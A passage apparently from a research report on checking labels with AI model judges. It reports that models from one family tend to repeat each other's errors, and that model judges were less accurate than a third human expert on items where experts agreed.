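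On a larger set, in which programs checked whether replies followed instructions, models from the first model's family were 18 points more likely than models from other families to repeat its error. The first follow-up model supported correct choices 11 points more often than wrong ones, but the second supported correct choices 10.5 points less often than wrong ones, so counting the second model's vote as further confirmation would have been a mistake. On ratings of search results, by contrast, follow-up models supported correct labels 17 points more often than wrong ones.

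In another set, two experts on science and technology agreed on the answers to 76 items, and a third, independent expert gave the same answer on 75. Six model judges were 11 to 25 percentage points less accurate than the third expert. This suggests that another expert's opinion would be a better check than another model's, at least on items that experts find clear. But the first two experts' shared answer was the reference label, so a mistake all three made would have counted as correct.
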